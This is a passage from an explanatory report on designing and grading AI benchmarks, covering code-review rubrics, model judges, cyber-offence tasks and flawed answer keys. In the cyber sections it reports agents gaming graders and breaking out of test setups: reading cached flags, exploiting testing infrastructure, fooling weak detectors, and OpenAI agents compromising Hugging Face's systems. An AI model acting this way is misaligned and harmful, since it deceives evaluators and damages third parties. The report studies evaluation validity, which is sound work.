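`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, so a user sees the same text either way. But the form of these calls is a blocker, so the second patch gets zero, the same score as a patch that does not compile.

The preference has an engineering reason. If the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` so that warnings go to a file, the first patch will send the whole message there, but the second will send only the first line and still print the rest on the screen. The task description also asks the agent to put all warning logs behind the new function, and the second patch leaves part of this warning outside it.

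The score of zero is harder to defend, because in a real review the maintainer could leave a one-line comment and the agent could correct the patch in a minute. Another maintainer might merge it as it stands. Zero is the right score if the question is whether the patch is ready to merge as submitted, but it gives a nearly finished patch the same score as a useless one.

A commentary titled *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that the benchmark moves the decision about what counts as good code from a single annotator to a group of maintainers and researchers, which makes the judgement more consistent and easier to trace, though still not objective. That seems right. METR's 68% figure illustrates the remaining subjectivity, since maintainers rejected many changes that their own projects had accepted.

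Sometimes a builder can turn such a preference into a test. In the jsonschema task, the grading program could temporarily redirect `LOG_WARNING()`, trigger a long warning and check that the whole message reaches the new destination. The second patch would fail this test, anyone could reproduce the failure, and no model would have to judge what is idiomatic. If nobody can write such a test, the builder could show the criterion to a second maintainer and keep it as a blocker only if both maintainers would reject a patch that fails it.

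### An 81% improvement in what?

Lu and colleagues give two different descriptions of FrontierCode's 81% reduction in grading errors. At the top of their announcement, they say its false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Further down, they say it has 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and misclassifications also include correct solutions that a verifier rejects.

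It matters a lot whether the 81% reduction applies only to wrong acceptances or also to wrong rejections. By Datacurve's count, SWE-bench Pro's verifiers misjudged 32.5% of attempts, mostly by rejecting correct ones. Reducing only the wrong acceptances by 81% would lower that total to 25.6%, while reducing both kinds of error by 81% would lower it to 6.2%. Cognition says the figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts but doesn't explain who decided which attempts were correct. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Until Cognition clarifies the figure, it is safer to assume that it covers only wrong acceptances.

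Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin, and in September 2026 it released its own coding model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) leads with that model's score of 50.0% on the 100 hardest tasks of FrontierCode 1.1, within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. Because Cognition built the benchmark, it knows better than other developers what the benchmark rewards.

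### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

In the original version of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three of the benchmark's overlapping sets: 51.8% on the full 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Each figure is the mean of five runs at the model's best reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks before acting. Version 1.1 kept the two larger sets and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online.

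Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, describes a larger revision. The tasks come from 55% more repositories and now include security patches and performance work. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and there are 43% more blockers.

Many of the new demands concern what Cognition calls *thoroughness*, which means meeting conditions that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent can be expected to infer from it and the existing code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. The lower-case "no" in the Astropy task was a requirement of this kind. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench task that spells out which features to leave out, what the hidden tests compare and how fast the program must be. Users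 rarely write such detailed requests, so leaving some conditions unstated makes the benchmark more realistic, but it also brings back the risk of undisclosed requirements. The maintainer who wrote the rubric knows the project well and may overestimate what a newcomer could infer, so trial solutions by researchers who didn't write the task are especially important.

In 80% of FrontierCode's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Reviewers had often found subtle faults in the merged code, and in one case an automated audit found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project. Fixing these faults improves the reference solutions, but it also means that "mergeable" in FrontierCode may be a higher standard than projects apply in practice. Grading the original human changes with the same rubrics would show how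 large the difference is, just as METR had its maintainers grade human changes.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
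| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, so the new version separates them much more clearly. The scores alone aren't enough to explain why. The weaker models may write worse code, overlook unstated requirements or lose track of larger changes. A buyer would learn more from a breakdown of failed blockers by type than from the total.

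Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, which is some evidence that the company didn't design version 2.0 to favor it. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. The benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the new tasks, so the drop came from the underlying Kimi K3 model rather than from Cognition fitting SWE-2 to version 1.1.

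Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead with 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The comparison is Anthropic's, and it shows Fable at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so the gap between their scores may overstate the difference between the models. At its highest setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at its second-highest.

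### How far to trust a model as judge

FrontierCode uses a model to grade the criteria that are hardest to test, so its results depend partly on how well that model judges code. Lu and colleagues don't name the model or report how often its verdicts match the maintainers'.

The audits of DeepSWE are one reason to be cautious about model judges, because Datacurve's judge seems to have overlooked many missing details that TestJack exposed by running new tests. A narrow question, such as whether every line of a warning goes through a certain function, should be easier to answer reliably than whether the code is good.

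A model used as a judge might also give higher scores to code written in its own style, which would raise its own results and perhaps those of closely related models.

Small judging errors add up when a single failed blocker means a score of zero. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good changes on each blocker, and these errors are independent, a flawless change has a $0.98^7$, or 87%, chance of passing seven blockers. With ten blockers, the chance falls to $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. The real loss is probably smaller, because programs check many of the blockers and a judge's errors tend to fall on the same difficult changes. Adding blockers should still lower the highest attainable score a little.

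NIST describes how it improved a rubric for model reviewers that detect cheating in records of agents' runs. It began with overzealous reviewers, for example by having them flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then checked the flagged cases by hand and used what they found to refine the rubric. Starting too strict made sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm, but nobody looks at a case that the reviewer never flagged. The same approach suits drafting a rubric for code quality. It is riskier in final grading, where an overzealous judge would give good work a zero and there may be nobody to correct it.

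A builder can measure most of these problems before publishing a score. Maintainers grade a sample of changes on each criterion without seeing the model's verdicts, and the builder calculates how often the judge is too lenient and how often it is too strict. Two maintainers should grade at least some of the changes, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. METR's study can't show how often maintainers agree, since only one maintainer graded each change. To look for favouritism, the builder can have judges from two companies grade the same changes and check whether each grades its own company's models more leniently than the other does. The builder can also regrade a few changes after renaming variables or rewording comments. These edits don't alter what the code does or how it does it, so a verdict that flips because of them is a poor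 basis for giving a change a zero.

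## Building and grading cyber-offence tasks

An attack is usually easier to grade than the quality of code, because a program can normally check whether the agent got the secret, crashed the target or took over the machine. It is harder to know what a success implies about attacks outside the test. That depends on how much information the agent had, how closely the target resembled a real one and whether anybody was defending it.

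| Kind of task | Example | What the agent gets | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Cybench | A small, deliberately weak system, often with its source code | Submitting the secret string | Large codebases and accidental flaws |
| Reproducing a known flaw | CyberGym | A real program's code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one | Turning the crash into an attack |
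| Exploiting or patching real software | CVE-Bench, BountyBench | A real application, with or without a description of its flaw | A specified kind of damage, or a repair | Moving from one machine to the next |
| Cyber range | MHBench | Access to a simulated network | Reaching valuable data or machines | Often, staff who notice the attack and respond |

### Forty competition tasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions for professional-level teams. In one task, MOTP, the agent faces a login page that requires a name, a password and three one-time codes. It gets a copy of the site's source code that contains a dummy flag. The real flag is on a separate server that the agent can reach only over the network, so it has to find a weakness in the copy and then exploit it on the server. The agent scores 1 if it submits the right flag and 0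 otherwise.

An agent that nearly succeeds gets the same all-or-nothing score as one that never finds the flaw, so the researchers also split each task into questions that lead towards the flag. GPT-4o answered all five of MOTP's questions correctly except the second, which asked for the file containing the flaw. The third question named that file, so GPT-4o's later recovery of the flag is no evidence that it could have found the flaw alone.

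Partial credit can also change the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most whole tasks without guidance (17.5%), but o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, answered the largest share of the questions correctly (46.8%). It solved 10% of the whole tasks. GPT-4o answered 28.7% of the questions correctly, partly because it submitted an answer to 49% of them, compared with 78% for o1-preview.

Cybench covers skills unevenly. Sixteen tasks involve cryptography and eight involve web security, but only two are in the category where an agent exploits a program to run its own code or gain higher privileges. The codebases are small, typically a few files, and their flaws are deliberate. The agent can therefore count on there being a flaw to find, unlike an attacker looking at a real system.

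### Solving time as a measure of difficulty

Cybench rates a task's difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Many competitions instead assign points in advance, based on the organisers' guess. In the 2024 experiments, solving time predicted the models' results well. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks with times of up to 11 minutes, and without guidance no model solved any task with a longer time.

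The times are estimates, because the researchers had to reconstruct them from the records each competition left. For the 17 tasks from HackTheBox, they found the earliest solution to each task among the eight teams that had solved every challenge, then subtracted the competition's start time. The figure therefore includes any time those teams spent on other work first. For MOTP, the organisers announced 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition that four teams had solved it. Because a second wave of tasks had come out after four hours and MOTP was labelled "easy", the researchers assumed it belonged to that wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the true figure could be over five times as long.

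A task's first solve time also tends to be shorter when more teams compete, because it is the time of the fastest team. HackTheBox's competition had 4,493 teams and MOTP's had a little over 500, so the same task would tend to look easier in HackTheBox's.

Tasks that people solve quickly can still be hard for models. All eight models failed a task that took a human team 4 minutes, while four of them solved one that took 11 minutes. Human solving times are good enough to put tasks in a rough order of difficulty and to make sure that a benchmark covers a wide range. A claim that a model can do "an hour of expert work" would need times from known people who worked on one task at a time.

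### A captured flag and the route to it

A long flag is hard to guess, so an agent that submits the correct one has almost certainly reached the place where the organisers stored it, but the flag is much weaker evidence of how the agent got there. In an early version of Cybench, the target server ran in the same environment as the agent, and the agent opened a session on the server instead of attacking it. In another case, an agent found the flag in cached data left over from the setup. Zhang, Perry and colleagues discovered these routes by inspecting the runs, then isolated the server and cleared the cache. They also cite a broken task on which o1-preview got the flag through a fault in OpenAI's testing infrastructure.

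Zhu and colleagues later audited ten benchmarks, and Cybench was one of the few that met every condition for task validity and outcome validity. It has a script that solves each task, and the agent can't get into the container that holds the answer.

In ExploitGym, agents turn known flaws into working attacks. To pass, an agent must retrieve a newly generated flag, and a model that reads the record of the run must also confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an overview of such benchmarks, ExploitGym's builders used two models as auditors, which agreed on 94% of 313 tasks, though both could miss the same shortcut.

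Whether it matters how an agent got a flag depends on the purpose of the score. A builder who wants to compare models' skill at web security should discard a flag that an agent got by breaking the test environment, but someone assessing danger should take it seriously, because breaking out of an environment is also an offensive ability. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that cheating and competence draw on the same capability in security tests. They conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target, and suggest measuring its security by the dollar cost of compromising it. For example, if an agent told to cheat can't compromise the environment on a budget of $10,000, and agents solve the tasks for less than that, the scores are more likely to reflect the intended skill.

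They also describe a less obvious error. If an agent writes its own program to test the target and a bug in that program causes a crash, a verifier that looks only for a crash would wrongly credit the agent with finding a flaw in the target.

### Reproducing a known flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by tying success to a specific flaw in a program. Its 1,507 tasks come from 188 open-source projects and the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on random inputs to find crashes. The agent gets a short description of the flaw and the source code from just before it was repaired, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw.

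The verifier runs this input on the program before and after the repair, and the input passes if it crashes only the old version. Both versions contain extra checks, called *sanitizers*, that force a crash when the program misuses memory. An input that passes very probably triggers the flaw that the repair removed, especially because Wang and colleagues tried to exclude repairs that fixed several problems at once.

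This check gives an agent no credit for an input that also crashes the repaired version, even though the agent may have discovered that the repair was incomplete or that the program has another flaw. Wang and colleagues examined such inputs and found 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unreported flaws.

The builders can change the difficulty by changing what the agent knows:

- At level 0 it gets only the code, as if it were searching for unknown flaws.
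- At level 1, the standard setting, it also gets the description.
- At level 2 it also learns where in the code the crash occurs.
- At level 3 it also sees the repair, like an attacker who studies an update that many users have not installed yet.

A CyberGym score should therefore be reported with its level. Even level 1 takes substantial work. Wang and colleagues cite research in which experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. But a crash shows only that the flaw exists, and an attacker would still have to turn it into control of the machine. The tasks are also limited to memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs, so they leave out stolen passwords, badly configured servers and most website flaws.

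Telling one flaw from another can be difficult even with both versions of a program. SEC-bench Pro has 183 flaws in JavaScript engines, the parts of web browsers that run the programs in web pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the benchmark's public grader could not reliably trace a crash to the intended source files, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI added an agent that reads the record of the attempt and checks whether repairing those files stops the crash.

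### Attacking and repairing real applications

CVE-Bench has 40 tasks based on critical flaws in real web applications. CVE is the numbering system for publicly known flaws. The agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight results, such as reading protected files, altering the database or logging in as an administrator. The agent can choose its method, but the builders need a reliable detector for every result. Zhu and colleagues found faults in two of the detectors.

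The first detector was for attacks that make the database pause. It searched the database's log for the pause command but didn't check that the database had carried it out. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a request, which raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

The second detector was for attacks that trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. It registered any contact with that server, but the agent was on the same network and could contact the server directly. Zhu and colleagues noticed this because agents passed in every trial run. After they blocked the direct route, the success rate fell by 10 points.

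With 40 tasks, these errors amount to 13 tasks and 4 tasks. Zhu and colleagues put the overall reduction at 33 points, which is less than the sum of the two errors, perhaps because the same attempts often benefited from both faults. A 33-point error is still very large for this benchmark, since the best agent in the original experiments, which used GPT-4o, exploited about 13% of the applications.

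BountyBench uses flaws reported through bug bounties, the rewards organisations pay to people who report faults, and includes repairing flaws as well as exploiting them. Wang and colleagues list it as having 40 tasks from 31 projects. Grading a repair requires regression tests as well as a repeat of the attack, because an agent could stop the attack by deleting the feature it targets. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw, trigger it and patch it. Its builders check the patched program with tests written by the software's developers, and had to make sure that these tests covered the code around the flaw.

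A model that is good at attacking software is not necessarily good at repairing it. Endor Labs, a security vendor, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 real code with flaws to fix. Fable 5's changes kept the software working in 59.8% of cases but passed the security check in only 19.0%. The benchmark is the vendor's own, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that buyers should not choose an agent for defence on offensive scores alone.

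### Attacks across a network

In a cyber range, the agent has to link several steps, such as breaking into one machine, finding login details there and using them to reach another. MHBench has 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Its builders modelled ten on real incidents, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, and generated the other 30 automatically.

MHBench counts a trial as a success if the agent captures at least one critical asset, such as an important database. An agent can therefore succeed without taking over most of the network. Two further measures, the number of successful trials and the share of all critical assets captured across trials, help show how much the agent achieved.

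The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also runs ranges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes the institute's range tests alongside Anthropic's own benchmarks. Ranges are closer to a real intrusion than the other kinds of task, but they are expensive to build, so there tend to be few of them. CyScenarioBench, a set of long offensive tasks, has ten challenges, each worth ten percentage points.

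### Which tests still separate the best models

Several of these benchmarks are now *saturated*, meaning the best models score so high that the tests no longer separate them. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic could run. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag tasks because they were saturated.

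| Benchmark | What the agent does | Best result reported | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Captures flags | Mythos Preview: 35 of 35 tasks | None |
| ExploitBench | Turns 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks | GPT-6 Astra: 100% | None |
| SRE-Bench | Analyses programs without their source code | GPT-6 Astra: 99.2% within four attempts | Hardly any |
| CyScenarioBench | Carries out long attacks | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 at least once, 59% on average | Some |
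| Sandbox Bench | Breaks software of the kind that isolates agents | GPT-6 Astra: 10 of 22 | Much |
| FrontierCyber | Finds and exploits flaws in real software and hardware | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 | Much |

The Astra results date from September 2026. The best result in CyberGym's original experiments was 22.0%, by GPT-5 in 2025, which is far too old to describe current models. But Anthropic still reported CyberGym results for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, alongside results for ExploitBench.

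ExploitBench shows how quickly models can reach the maximum score on a hard test. It awards credit in stages, from reaching the flawed code through causing a crash to running the attacker's own code. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, none of the publicly available models in the original experiments reached the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview, which was not public, reached it on 18. Astra then achieved the maximum score even at its lowest reasoning effort.

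For that 100% score, OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if at least one of five attempts succeeded completely, even if the attack used a different flaw. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw in the task description, so it recalled another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore suspects that the model's exposure to old flaws inflated the score.

To check, OpenAI built a new set from 20 flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026) disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Memory of published attacks can't explain these results, so the improvement is real even if the 100% is too high.

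### Conditions that make attacks look easier

Many tests lack the obstacles that an attacker would meet. ExploitGym ran its tasks with the target's standard defences off and then with them on. The strongest model, Claude Mythos, exploited 157 of 898 flaws without the defences and 45 with them. The first figure alone would overstate the model's success against ordinary, protected software more than threefold.

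An agent's ability to avoid detection also matters. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra on 22 short challenges. Astra's success rate averaged 100% in both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but only 52% in evasion. In a range without defenders, an agent can make as many mistakes as its budget allows. The MHBench paper reports that 47% to 90% of the commands from earlier agents were irrelevant to the goal. On a monitored network, each of those commands could have raised an alarm.

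Real networks also contain ordinary traffic, broken machines and systems of no use to an attacker. A benchmark that leaves these out saves the agent much of the searching. An automated tool had already found every vulnerability in CyberGym, and these may be easier to trigger than the ones such a tool misses.

Small differences in the target can also matter. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the official version that people use. Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours, so the conclusion still held, but if the experts had not examined the build, they would have reported a success against a weaker target than they intended.

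### Conditions that hide an ability

Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability, because many models refuse requests that look like hacking, and a refusal counts as a failure. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the tasks and solves half of the rest. Its score is 35%, although it might have solved 50% if it had tried them all. Excluding the refused tasks only partly fixes this, because the model may refuse the most dangerous-looking tasks, and these may be harder or easier than the others. ExploitGym ran the models under special access programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic to avoid safety filters, but some refusals remained.

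Tests with small budgets also understate ability. In Cybench's original experiments, the agent could take only 15 steps and remembered only the last three. American and British government institutes later tested a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100 steps and a different harness. It scored 26.5%, up from the older version's 17.5%, and solved a task that had taken human teams 75 minutes. No task solved in the original experiments had taken them more than 11 minutes. Some of that gain may have come from the newer model. On ExploitGym, raising the time limit from two hours to six increased successes by the same model, Claude Mythos, from 157 to 204. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within half an hour, so a short test would have understated the difference between the two models.

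The harness made the largest difference on MHBench. Claude Sonnet 4 captured a critical asset in 3 of the 40 networks with the best earlier harness and in 37 with Incalmo, a harness by MHBench's builders. Incalmo lets the model choose broad steps, such as searching a machine for information, and leaves the exact commands to specialised agents. Each of the ten models compared succeeded in six to nine of ten representative networks with Incalmo and in none with the earlier harness.

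An evaluator who had used only the earlier harness might have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 posed little threat to networks of this kind. Errors that lower a score are therefore more serious when the purpose is to rule out danger. A success under poor conditions still proves that the model can do the task in the test, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may only have refused, run out of time or had bad tools. Before treating a low score as reassuring, evaluators should remove the safeguards, try the best available harness, allow a generous budget and make several attempts.

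A model's measured success depends on how many attempts it gets. If it succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at a task, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the share of tasks solved at least once is more relevant for ruling out danger. The average success rate per attempt is more informative about attacks on a closely monitored network, where the first failure may alert the defenders.

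### How laboratories use the scores

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

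Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI slowed development, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and expanded its tests. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Acting before the level was confirmed makes sense because stronger elicitation usually reveals more ability, so most testing errors are underestimates.

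Benchmarks alone could not have settled the final rating, because ExploitBench was saturated and its targets are old versions of one component. OpenAI relied heavily on its experts' tests against a current browser and an operating system. In these tests, Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised the runs for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both targets and built working attacks.

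OpenAI also reports results from Irregular that seem to conflict with its own. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, and the two teams may have meant different things by "hardened". The two successes in OpenAI's tests outweigh Irregular's failures as evidence that Astra can sometimes successfully attack hardened software. They are weaker evidence that it can do so across "many" critical systems, so the rating is partly a cautious judgement about targets that nobody tested.

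Anthropic uses its evaluations to decide who gets access to its models. It limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders and planned to block most high-risk requests in later models for the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use, and Mythos 5, which has its cyber abilities unblocked, is for trusted partners. A benchmark score for Mythos 5 therefore doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do with Fable 5, and a score for Fable 5 with its safeguards on would understate what someone who stole the underlying model could do with it.

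The tests themselves can cause harm. While running ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a third party that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It later built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks in which an agent could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of its assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. ExploitGym now keeps the environment offline throughout. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. These decisions were based on how models behaved during the tests, which pass rates do not measure.

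### Test scores and attacks in the field

FrontierCyber and OpenAI's expert tests show how far the strongest model can get against difficult targets. But there are many more easy targets, which attackers may prefer and weaker models may be able to handle. A model could score zero on hardened browsers and still help a criminal try to break into thousands of poorly maintained servers.

The high scores could be accurate even if real attackers seemed to use only familiar methods. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their models' strongest cyber abilities, so few attackers probably have them, and an attack that uses an unknown flaw may go unnoticed for months. Researchers also can't isolate AI's contribution from field reports, because the number of attackers and the quality of detection change at the same time.

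To estimate the danger from attacks on easy targets, evaluators would need to test cheap open models on ordinary, badly maintained systems and report the cost of each success. Evaluators can already estimate such costs. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. For an attacker with thousands of possible targets, such a fall in cost could matter more than a slightly higher score on the hardest tasks.

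## Writing expert questions and reliable answer keys

Reasoning benchmarks usually grade models against a key of answers that people worked out. If an answer in the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses the point. Fewer people can spot these mistakes in harder questions.

### Who writes the questions and who checks them

Researchers led by David Rein published GPQA (graduate-level, Google-proof questions and answers) in 2023. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one. Another expert answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a further expert answered the new version. Three people with expertise in other fields also answered each question. They could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but got 34%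 right, compared with 65% for the experts. GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions (out of 448) that, with few exceptions, both experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics and the rest in subjects from chemistry to the humanities. CAIS and Scale AI organised it and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best submissions. One question is about how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the organisers first put each submission to several leading models. A question could go to human review only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did worse than chance. Experts then reviewed the questions in two rounds, but did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.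 About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The others need a short answer, which a language model compares with the answer key.

Epoch AI had mathematicians write and vet the problems in FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The model submits its answer, often a whole number or a formula, as a short Python function. A program checks what the function returns, so no judge has to interpret a written answer.

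Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath questions, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. Other developers don't have this access, so the 50 withheld questions allow a fairer comparison of their models with OpenAI's.

### Keeping only the questions that models miss

Benchmark builders can make a test harder by discarding questions that models already answer correctly. But this filter keeps nearly all questions with a wrong answer key, because correct answers to them are marked wrong.

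Suppose experts write 100 questions and get ten of the answer keys wrong. The screening models solve 80% of the 90 sound questions, or 72, and miss the other 18. They are also marked wrong on all ten questions with wrong keys, because their answers, right or wrong, don't match the keys. The builders keep these 28 questions, ten of which have wrong keys, so screening alone raises the error rate from 10% to 36%.

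In general, if a share $e$ of the original keys is wrong and the models solve a share $a$ of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

The problem gets worse as models improve. Wrong keys would make up 12% of the final test if models solved 20% of the sound questions, and 69% if they solved 95%.

HLE's contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 questions went to human review. A contributor whose question was too easy could reword it and try again. Rewording can make a question require more knowledge, but it can also defeat a model by making the question vague, and contributors competing for a prize have little reason to check which has happened.

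GPQA Diamond's filter works in the opposite direction, because it keeps a question only if experts agree with the key. Suppose that, on the same 100 questions, each of two experts has a 65% chance of matching a correct key and a 10% chance of matching a wrong one. If they work independently, about 38 of the 90 questions with correct keys survive, and on average only 0.1 of the ten with wrong keys. The filter therefore also removes about 52 good questions, including many of the hardest. Real experts are less independent than this, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

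The experts' 65% accuracy also gives some idea of how reliable GPQA was before this filtering. Their accuracy rises to 74% after excluding the clear mistakes they conceded on reading the writers' explanations. The remaining disagreements include wrong keys, ambiguous questions and mistakes the experts didn't recognise, so up to about a quarter of the unfiltered questions were open to doubt.

HLE's organisers could have used their filter and still had a reliable answer key if experts had solved the surviving questions from scratch. Checking works best after filtering, because the errors are then concentrated in a smaller set of questions. A limit of five minutes per question leaves too little time to check the questions most likely to have wrong answers.

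### The audit of chemistry and biology answers

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for science, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. As Ríos (2025) describes in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, an agent called Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent experts also examined questions. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on how one read the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share more exactly, as 29%, and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

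The 30% applies to about an eighth of HLE. Applying it to the mathematics questions would be a mistake, because a mathematical answer can be proved, while a biological one often depends on which organism or experiment the question writer had in mind. A paper that contradicts an answer is also evidence of an error but not proof, since papers can be wrong or out of date, and a search agent that searches long enough will often find one that disagrees.

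The organisers partly confirmed the finding. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and with 15.4% in the public set as a whole. These lower rates may reflect a different standard, because an expert can accept an answer that some published paper contradicts. Disagreement can also mean that the expert was wrong. Still, 18% is too high for a test on which developers advertise gains of a few points. The organisers responded with HLE-Rolling, a version they update as people report errors and submit new questions.

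### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the problem, answer and written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times to show reviewers where their answers consistently differed from the key. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

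Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the written solution, which does not affect the score, so more than 27% of HLE is sound. The uncertain group also reflects the reviewers' limits as much as problems with the questions, because it includes most of the doubtful items in engineering and the humanities, where the team had no reliable way to settle the answer.

The models' scores give a better estimate of the share of questions that changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole test after the corrections, and 38.04 points on the questions whose problem or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the test. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the other two.

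| Model | Whole test, before → after | Changed questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
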